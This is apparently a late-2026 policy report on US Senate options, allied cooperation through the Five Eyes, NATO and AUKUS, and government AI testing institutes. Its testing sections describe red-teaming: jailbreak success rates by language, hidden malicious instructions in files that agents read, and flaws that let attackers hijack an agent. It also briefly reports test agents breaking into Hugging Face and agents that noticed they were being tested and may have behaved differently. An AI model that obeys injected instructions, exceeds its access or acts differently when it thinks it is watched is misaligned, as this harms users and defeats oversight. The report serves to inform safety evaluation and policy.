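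It would also help to know how much the controls slow Chinese developers. Roll Call reports that advanced chips have reached China through third countries, which suggests that some buyers are evading the controls. The administration loosened the controls in May by licensing sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China, but Roll Call reports that these sales made up less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, so the loosening had changed little by then.

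### What the Senate can do

The Senate cannot negotiate with China. A treaty negotiated by the president needs a two-thirds Senate vote, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. The Van Hollen letter has 17 signatures, 50 fewer than that. Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 seats in 2026, so even if all of them had voted for a treaty, it would have needed at least 20 Republicans. That number may change when a new Senate meets in January 2027.

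The signatures understate support for an agreement, since Sanders and others who did not sign might vote for one. But there is little sign that 20 Republicans would. Before the May summit, many senators of both parties opposed concessions to China, according to NOTUS's *Bipartisan Senators Push Tough China Stance Before Trump-Xi Summit*. At a hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead in AI, according to Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026). Senator Steve Daines, a Republican, praised the September summit for bringing stability, but IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* also quotes him as saying, "It's very important that we continue to lead."

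Some Republicans worry about the dangers, though a senator can worry about them and still want the United States to stay ahead. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats in September on a bill to address the most catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the administration in May about the security risks of advanced AI, but *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents intensifying competition with China as part of the same problem.

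A president can avoid the two-thirds vote. In 1972 Congress used a joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house, to approve an interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missiles. An AI agreement could take the same route, or the president could conclude an executive agreement alone. In either case, Trump would have to want the agreement.

Congress can also pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, which in 2026 meant at least 13 Republicans. They then need a majority in each house and the president's signature. If he vetoes a bill, Congress can override him with two-thirds of those voting in each house.

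Laws can affect other countries without a treaty. Schumer and the Republican Pete Ricketts are among the sponsors of a bill that would have the government work with allies to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversarial nations. If an ally did not impose its own controls, American controls would apply to its companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML. The bill partly uses a threat to get allies to coordinate, which may work with an ally that depends on American technology but could make it less willing to help with other things.

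Another bill, from the Republican Tom Cotton, would require location tracking on advanced chips. A House committee approved a similar version 42 to 0. Tracking is meant to stop smuggling, but it could also help monitors check an agreement by showing them where the chips are, though not what they are computing. Industry groups warned that the bill would reinforce the perception abroad that American products cannot be trusted. Republicans agreed to attach both bills to the annual defence bill, but as of September that bill was stalled until after the November elections.

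Senators can otherwise only press the president through letters, hearings and nonbinding resolutions. The effect of the Van Hollen letter is hard to measure. The September summit led to further talks and a channel for AI incidents, but not to a pause. Bessent had proposed the channel three days before the senators wrote, so the idea cannot have come from their letter. The House Democrats had asked for a similar channel two days before Bessent's proposal, but he had probably prepared the proposal before their letter arrived.

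### Promises abroad without a federal law

Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models by late November 2026. This weakens any promise an American president makes to other countries. Suppose he agrees that American companies will test every frontier model before release and report serious incidents to a foreign government. If the tests are voluntary, a company can refuse, and the president must find another law that lets him compel it.

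Trump says his administration already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". It has used some power of this kind. In August, five Democratic senators asked it to explain how it was limiting access to advanced models. They complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked for a clear public framework, partly to give allies confidence in the United States as a source of AI (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Another government would have a similar reason to want a law, which would stay in force until Congress changed it. A president who restricts models case by case can lift the restrictions in the same way, and the next president may not impose them at all.

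Even a treaty might not be enough, because some treaties bind the United States under international law but need a further law before American courts will enforce them against private companies. Without that law, the United States could violate such a treaty because one company declined to cooperate. China's government can more easily order its companies to comply, but outsiders have more trouble finding out whether they do.

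If the United States first restrains its companies through domestic law, it can no longer offer that restraint to China in exchange for something. This objection to legislating first is strongest for a pause and much weaker for tests and incident reports, which protect Americans whatever China does.

These measures also have the most support from both parties. On 15 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to advance legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the members cited dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved. On 19 November, House members announced a caucus on AI safety and innovation to push for such laws. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) reports that seven of its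 26 founding members were Republicans, and considers that notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

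## Five Eyes, NATO and AUKUS as a base for cooperation on AI

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio suggested to senators that allied work on defences against dangerous AI could start with the Five Eyes. That partnership already had secure networks, staff with security clearances and decades of practice in sharing secrets. NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American countries, has some of the same advantages, and so does AUKUS, the defence pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. All three now do some work on AI, mostly on cybersecurity or military uses of AI. None of this work obliges members to limit or inspect frontier models.

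### Joint cybersecurity guidance

The Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom to share intercepted foreign communications. Each of the five countries has a cybersecurity agency that advises companies and the public. Since 2023 these agencies have written joint documents on AI, sometimes with agencies from other countries.

The series began in November 2023 with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British National Cyber Security Centre wrote with its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, among them France, Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. The guidelines are mainly for companies that build AI systems, and they cover four stages:

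- **Design:** developers should work out how an attacker might misuse or damage the system before they choose a model and its training data.
- **Development:** they should check the suppliers of their data, software and models, and keep records of what they used.
- **Deployment:** they should protect the model and the computers it runs on, prepare for incidents, and release a model only after security tests.
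- **Operation:** they should monitor how the system behaves and what users send to it, deliver updates safely and share what they learn.

The later documents deal with narrower subjects:

| Date | Subject | Countries whose agencies signed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Using AI tools safely | Five Eyes, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, Sweden |
| April 2024 | Running AI systems that another organisation built | Five Eyes |
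| May 2025 | Protecting the data that AI systems learn from | United States, Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom |
| December 2025 | AI in industrial control systems | Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands |
| May 2026 | AI agents | Five Eyes |
| June 2026 | The effect of frontier AI on cyber risk | Five Eyes |
| October 2026 | Managing the cost and limits of AI use | Five Eyes |

The April 2024 guidance is mainly about theft. Its lead author was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret American government networks. The agencies advised operators to keep model weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network or in special hardware. The May 2025 guidance is about sabotage. It advises organisations to record where their training data came from and to use digital signatures, which reveal whether anyone has altered a file.

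The May 2026 guidance comes closest to addressing the danger of losing control of AI. It covers AI agents, which make decisions and take actions on their own, and Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance on them. The risks it lists include unintended access rights, unexpected behaviour, and confusion about who is responsible when something goes wrong. CISA (2026) advises organisations not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to monitor them continuously. Two months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The advice fits that case well, but OpenAI was not required to follow it.

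On 22 June the heads of six agencies, two of them American, warned business leaders that frontier models would soon transform both cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They asked organisations to do five things:

1. disconnect systems that do not need to be online
2. install security updates faster
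3. deal with old software that no longer gets updates
4. limit who can reach critical systems
5. rehearse their response to a breach.

The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new. Most of the work would fall to the organisations that AI might help someone attack, and the agencies' statement included few requests to the companies that build the models. The agencies could, for example, have asked frontier developers to warn them before releasing a model with strong hacking skills.

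The October guidance has even less to do with the most advanced AI. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes advice on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. An attacker can use up an organisation's allowance until its AI tools stop working, and the agencies suggest reserving capacity for cyber defence. They also note that a sudden jump in use may mean someone is stealing data.

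These documents are not binding, and no agency checks whether companies comply. That makes them easier for governments to agree on, but their effect is hard to measure because nobody has to report whether they followed the advice. A company that operates in all five countries does benefit from getting one set of advice instead of five. A government can make the advice compulsory within its own borders. CISA, for instance, can issue directives that civilian federal agencies must obey, but these do not apply to private companies or to allies.

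The five countries' interior and security ministers went a little further in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" for cybersecurity. They also shared lessons from national exercises in which officials had rehearsed an AI emergency, and discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny. If the five governments agreed on those characteristics, a warning from one would mean the same thing to the others. However, the ministers reported no such agreement and set no deadline for providing access.

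### NATO's principles and purchases

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, and the alliance revised it in July 2024. The strategy has six principles for military AI. Military AI must be used lawfully, and people must remain responsible for it. Staff must be able to understand and trace how a system works. The system must be reliable for a defined purpose, and its users must try to reduce bias. Operators must also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

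Governability would be a sensible rule for any powerful AI, but NATO's version covers only what the alliance and its members' forces use, not what a company trains or tests in its own data centre. Each member applies the principles to its own forces, with help from a NATO board on data and AI that cannot inspect or punish members. The 2024 revision called for alliance-wide testing and evaluation, partly through members' existing test centres. Those centres could one day test frontier models too, if the companies or their governments provided access.

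NATO's decisions in 2025 were mostly about getting AI into use faster. In March it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders combine intelligence and plan operations. In June its leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months. In November its communications agency signed a contract with Google for cloud computing and AI on equipment with no connection to the public internet. These contracts make NATO a customer of American AI companies and give it no authority over how they develop their models. But the Google contract suggests that a company's software can run inside a secure allied network.

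NATO's best-known promise, that members will treat an attack on one as an attack on all, is of limited use for AI security. Members have agreed since 2014 that a cyberattack can trigger it, which would include an attack by a hostile state using AI. But the promise works by deterring enemies, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an American company's own test.

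### AUKUS and the licences it needs

AUKUS has two parts. Pillar I will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, while Pillar II covers other military technology. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* lists quantum technology, cyber, undersea warfare, and autonomy and AI among Pillar II's fields. *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (Nicastro, 2024), a review for the US Congress, reported that at least eight groups of officials were running the work, including one on AI and autonomy and one on information sharing.

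The clearest result so far is a system for finding submarines. Aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for underwater sounds, and crews must pick out a submarine from the noise. The three AUKUS countries jointly developed algorithms that analyse data from all their sonobuoys. They first used the algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft during Talisman Sabre, a military exercise in 2025. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, the algorithms let the forces find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but the department has not published figures that would let outsiders check this. An officer who worked on the trial said in the department's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) that the aircraft's operators "are always in control".

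The trial shows that three governments can pool sensitive data and use it to build AI. But these algorithms do one job for three navies and air forces, whereas a frontier model can do many things and belongs to a company that also sells it to the public.

Export licensing was a major obstacle even for this kind of work. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of listed military goods and related software and technical data. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* explains that the State Department administers these rules and that Pillar II may require American firms to get licences. An engineer in Virginia could therefore need a licence to send the code for a military system to a colleague in Adelaide.

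The three countries have since removed many of these requirements. An American exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, three years after they announced the pact, and Britain and Australia made matching changes. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* describes the exemption's conditions. British and Australian organisations must join a list of authorised users, and more than 700 have done so. Everyone involved in a transfer must be an authorised user or have registered with the State Department, and the item must not be on a list of excluded technologies.

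During a sample period, the State Department found that this list kept about 18% of relevant requests outside the exemption. That figure may understate the list's effect, because it counts a routine spare part the same as a secret sensor. The list still includes classified payloads for underwater drones, which the three defence ministers chose as Pillar II's first major project on 30 May 2026. In the Australian Naval Institute's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting*, the ministers supported narrowing the list, but this was a political commitment, and the old list was still in force when Squire Patton Boggs wrote about it.

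Licences are only part of the problem. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025) reports that witnesses and MPs at a British parliamentary hearing in October 2025 discussed slow security clearances, different national rules for classifying documents and the case for a special AUKUS visa. Sophia Gaston, a researcher at King's College London, told a parliamentary committee that politics was the biggest factor, whether it helped or hindered, and that pressure had to come from the top. She also saw cultural obstacles within institutions after the reform, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

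The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in April 2026 that AUKUS Pillar II had "so far failed to deliver on its promise", according to London Loves Business' *MPs warn AUKUS risks collapse amid funding delays and submarine shortages*. The committee wanted the partners to pause the search for new members and agree quickly on practical projects. The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* is more positive and credits the governments with progress on export controls and on making their AI systems work together. Both assessments can be right, because the governments spent years removing barriers before they produced many results.

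AI companies replace their models much faster than the three governments changed their rules. If sharing each new model needed a similar reform, the model would be obsolete before the allies could use it. A standing exemption for AI tests and defensive tools would avoid this delay if the governments agreed on it before an emergency.

### How governments share secrets

A secret passes through several checks before a foreign official sees it. In the United States they work roughly like this:

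1. An official classifies the information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do.
2. Anyone who wants to see it needs a clearance at that level, which follows an investigation of their background. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work.
3. An official decides whether foreign governments may have it. One marking allows release to the Five Eyes, and another forbids release to any foreigner.
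4. The government that receives it promises to protect it to a similar standard.

Under the rule of originator control, whoever produced a secret decides who else may see it. If the NSA gives a report to Britain, the British may not pass it to France or publish it without American consent. NATO has a similar rule for information that its members contribute.

The rule encourages sharing because agencies are more willing to pass on a secret if they can control where it goes next. In 2010, an English court ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former detainee. The foreign secretary had fought to keep them secret, arguing that the United States might otherwise share less.

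The same rule can slow the response to an AI incident. Suppose the NSA discovers that a new model can break into the computers that control a certain type of power station, and it tells Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The British officials may know which companies run such power stations, but the engineers there probably lack clearances, so the officials must ask the NSA before warning them. Agencies often prepare for this by writing a less secret version of a report, with the advice but not the source. The NSA could write "disconnect this equipment" without saying which model it had tested or how.

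These channels are poorly suited to sharing a private company's model, partly because the government does not own it. Under American rules, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company that trains a model with its own money and data normally keeps control of it. The NSA's test results may therefore be Top Secret while the company sells the model to the public. A foreign government that wants both the results and the model needs consent from the NSA and from the company.

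An official can read an intelligence report in a locked room and hand it back, but testers have to run an AI model to examine it, often on many expensive chips. If the company sends them the weights, one careless or dishonest person could leak the model. If they use the model on the company's servers instead, the company may learn secrets from their questions, such as which weaknesses they are worried about, and it can cut off their access. A secure data centre with no outside connection avoids most of these problems, but someone has to pay for it and keep the model up to date.

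The people who know the most about AI models may not have clearances. AI companies hire researchers from around the world, including from countries whose citizens would struggle to get an American clearance. A company's best experts on a model might therefore not be allowed to read the government's report on it.

### Could an ally see the results of American tests?

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

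Companies take part voluntarily. A company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The company and the government choose those partners together, mainly so that organisations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before criminals get similar tools. The order expressly creates no licence or other compulsory approval for new models.

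Under the order, officials may share the test results with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention allies, but it does not forbid sharing with them either. The NSA could therefore mark a result for release to the Five Eyes, as it does with other secrets, though an ally has no right to ask for it. The model's developer may also have a say, because the government must protect the developer's intellectual property and respect nondisclosure terms when it gets access to a model.

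The order does not define "trusted partner", so it is also unclear whether an ally or one of its companies could become one. Suppose the government gets a model on 1 September and American banks get it on 1 October. A Canadian bank that is not a trusted partner would have to wait for the public release, when attackers could get the model too. The Canadian bank might run much of the same software as its American competitors but have less time to repair it.

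Three days later, Trump signed a separate memorandum on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mentions allies once. The director of national intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the secretary of state must then develop a strategy to share the findings with allies, again "as appropriate". An ally may therefore learn what American intelligence thinks of a Chinese model, but this passage does not cover American models. The memorandum replaced an October 2024 memorandum in which President Joe Biden had told the Pentagon to study developing and using AI with selected allies.

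NSPM-11 also directs officials to set up exchanges of data and models between national security agencies, but its definition of those agencies covers only American ones. The methods for testing AI in national security work, which the NSA and the director of national intelligence had to submit for review within 120 days, are more promising for allies because officials may publish them where appropriate. If they do, British testers could use the same methods on the same model and produce comparable results without seeing any of the American ones.

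Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11 within 90 days, and it could contain arrangements for allies that the public text leaves out. Close allies might also get results informally. Judging by the public documents, an ally could see American results if Washington chose to share them, but it cannot count on that in an emergency.

The NSA has good reasons to keep such tests secret. If it published the questions, a company could train a model to do well or badly on them. Publishing detailed results would also show attackers which model to steal and what to use it for. But these reasons apply much less to sharing the results with another government that already protects American secrets. The threshold may be even easier to share, and an ally could use it to decide which models in its own country need attention.

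### What the partnerships could carry

Existing partnerships are well suited to sharing warnings. If an American agency detects an attempt to steal weights from a data centre in Australia, it already knows whom to call and has a secure line. Staff on both sides hold clearances, and many have worked together. A new organisation would need years to build these relationships and channels, and AI is advancing too quickly to wait. Giving the government institutes that test AI models access to the existing channels could also help with joint testing, as long as enough of their staff had clearances.

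Protecting AI models from theft is another task that suits these alliances. In NSPM-11, Trump told security agencies to help willing companies vet their staff, rehearse attacks and share intelligence on threats, including attempts to copy a model by training another one on its answers. An American company may run the same model in data centres in several allied countries, and a thief will look for the least secure one. Allies could agree to vet staff and protect buildings to the same standard. Every government would gain from this, though they would have to agree on who pays.

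The Five Eyes are less suited to Bengio's laboratories, which were ideally to be independent of government, because the partnership is built around intelligence agencies. Some of these agencies also break into foreign computers, so when a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, they may be tempted to keep it for their own operations instead of telling the maker to repair it. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of such flaws, but companies take part voluntarily and the order gives allies no role in it.

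Membership also limits what these partnerships can do. China belongs to none of them, so they cannot provide the limits on frontier development that the Van Hollen letter called for. They are not much better suited to coordinating on chips, because the Netherlands, home of ASML, is in NATO but not in the Five Eyes or AUKUS, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, is in none of them. Most countries would also have no say in rules the members wrote, although they use the same software and are exposed to the same attacks.

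A small group could still do useful work first and share it later. Several of the 18 countries that endorsed the 2023 guidelines had no alliance with the United States, which shows that countries can share advice more widely than secrets. But as with the secret work in Bengio's laboratories, outsiders such as China may be less willing to join wider rules if the five countries keep their best tests and defences to themselves.

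### Confidence in Washington in 2026

All these arrangements depend heavily on the United States, which has most of the frontier AI companies and the largest intelligence agencies. Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether allies can rely on the United States.

In January, Trump threatened eight European NATO members with tariffs in a dispute over his wish to acquire Greenland from Denmark, one of the eight, but he dropped the threat within a week. In June, shortly before the Five Eyes agencies issued their joint warning, his administration barred Anthropic from offering its most advanced models to foreign users. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this led the company to freeze access to those models almost everywhere. The agencies were therefore telling organisations to use AI for defence just after many had lost access to some of the best tools.

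*Allies and partners*, from the American think tank the Atlantic Council, finds that allies have reasonable concerns about depending entirely on American AI. They fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" to turn off their systems and force them into a diplomatic agreement. Many have responded by supporting their own companies and requiring firms to keep data in the country, which makes joint AI projects harder. The United States has a similar worry about its own suppliers. In NSPM-11, Trump told security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. An allied government that relies on an American model might reasonably want the same guarantee from Washington.

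Other evidence suggests that the partnerships are holding. At the AUKUS meeting in May, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, said Trump had ordered the partners to move "full steam ahead", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). The agencies' continued work is better evidence, since Hegseth had reason to sound confident. They published joint guidance before and after the June restrictions, and in August the American representative joined the other four in promising timely access to frontier models. The Atlantic Council also found that, as of early 2026, a shift in government contracts away from American AI was a risk but largely had not happened.

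In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that does not include the United States. The announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* covers common standards, regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and possibly coordinated tests. The two governments plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate. They can share their own findings that way without asking Washington, but they would need the NSA's permission to pass on any finding that came from the NSA.

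## The network of government AI testing institutes

Someone has to test an AI model before the Five Eyes can pass on a warning about it. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to do this testing, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the United Kingdom. Both belong to an international network that develops common ways of testing. The network has ten members, including countries outside the Five Eyes such as Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Members don't have to follow the network's advice.

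### From San Francisco to a new name

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed its founding document and could have joined, but according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the US government announced in September that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* described China, which had attended the first AI summit in Britain in 2023, as "notable by its absence".

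The members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. They also released the findings of a first joint test and a statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

President Trump took office two months later, and American priorities changed. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. He complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that CAISI's new tasks included looking for hidden flaws in foreign AI and opposing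 excessive regulation by foreign governments. The institute would still test American models for dangers to national security.

Six months later, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its own name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's changed priorities and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with AI. The timing suggests the name also suited Washington, but there is no public evidence that the Americans asked for it.

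Members have different reasons for taking part. The British government hopes that better tests will build public trust in AI. CAISI wants the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. These aims are compatible as long as the work stays technical, because a government that wants to beat China and one that wants to reassure its citizens both need accurate tests.

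In February 2026, the network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. It completed its first full guidance later that year, around a meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance is for independent testers. The guidance covers how to choose a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out everything a model can do, and record the results.

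### The joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a pilot, in 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, on its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in different languages. Small differences in method affected the results, and later exercises concentrated on method.

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders. Every other member except the United States also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institutes chose two models with published weights,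 Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and gave both up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model scored the answers, and people who knew the language then scored them again.

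On average across the languages, the human scorers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English result. Jailbreaks got past the safeguards most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

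The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, again without the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

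For fraud and leaks, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as a fake email account. The tasks came in three types:

- The user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction.
- The user asked for something harmless that a careless agent could do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

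Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. They also count both dangerous behavior and incompetence as failures. An agent could fail a harmless task because it refused or could not work the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures.

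Some agents noticed that the situation was not real. When researchers asked one to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, it did so, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The agent might have refused if it had thought the application was real, so the test may not show how it would behave in real use.

South Korea's institute also varied how random the models' answers were, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models usually passed more tasks in its tests, with one exception it could not explain. France's institute tried simpler instructions for the AI model that scored the results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart followed up by jointly testing whether agents leak data during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them.

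### How the scorer can change the result

The second exercise shows how two countries could test the same model and reach different results. The AI scorer and the human scorers disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Answers on which the AI scorer and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
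| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The AI and human scorers disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one prompt, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether he could run a DNA test on it. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended asking a lawyer. The AI scorer accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human scorer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user.

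If one institute used the AI scorer and another used people, they would disagree on almost 19 of every 100 answers in Japanese. The average gap between the two models was 11.4 percentage points, so the choice of scorer could matter more than the choice of model. The effect on the total would be smaller if the AI scorer was too strict on some answers and too lenient on others, because the errors would partly cancel out.

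Translation can also change what a test measures. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some misuse prompts made no sense as tests in that setting. In the third exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent had to use, and the tool then failed. With 156 tasks, three such failures can lower a pass rate by about two percentage points.

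The results still have some value despite these problems. Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the differences in scores between English and other languages reflected real differences in the answers. But the institutes ran most of the tests only once, with few human scorers. If governments agreed on a safety threshold but not on how to score the test, the same model could pass in one country and fail in another.

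### What CAISI and UK AISI do together

The American and British institutes have worked together more closely than the network as a whole. Their governments agreed in April 2024 to develop tests jointly. That autumn the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they then tested OpenAI's o1. They had access to both models before release and published their findings afterward.

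The published reports covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. In the American part of the o1 test, the model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. The results show that o1 was better at hacking than its predecessors. They don't show whether it was safe to release, because neither government had set a limit to compare them against. The testers also had little time, and someone who worked with the model for longer might have gotten better results.

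Developers can benefit from these tests too. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI tried to get past the same product's safeguards against biological misuse. Free testing by expert attackers gives companies a good reason to take part, but a weaker one when they are in a hurry or expect bad news.

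### Access that companies and Washington can withdraw

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the agreements are not legally binding and that the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart, UK AISI, on feedback to the companies. UK AISI also tests unreleased models on a voluntary basis. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American framework for testing models' hacking skills, which the White House completed in August 2026, is voluntary too.

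This access can easily end. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been given the model. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

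Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports the American explanation that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. Having fewer testers also reduces the chance of a leak, but British defenders, like the Canadian bank in the previous section, would have had less time to prepare.

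The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American companies could again give UK AISI early access. Rozen, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, took this as a sign of a softer American position on international AI safety. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day. When Bloomberg asked him how long it would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

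An institute does not need permission to test a model whose weights are public. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If companies deny institutes access to closed models, testers can still learn a lot about what attackers will soon be able to do, but only after the best closed models have been in use for months.

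### Money, secrecy and authority

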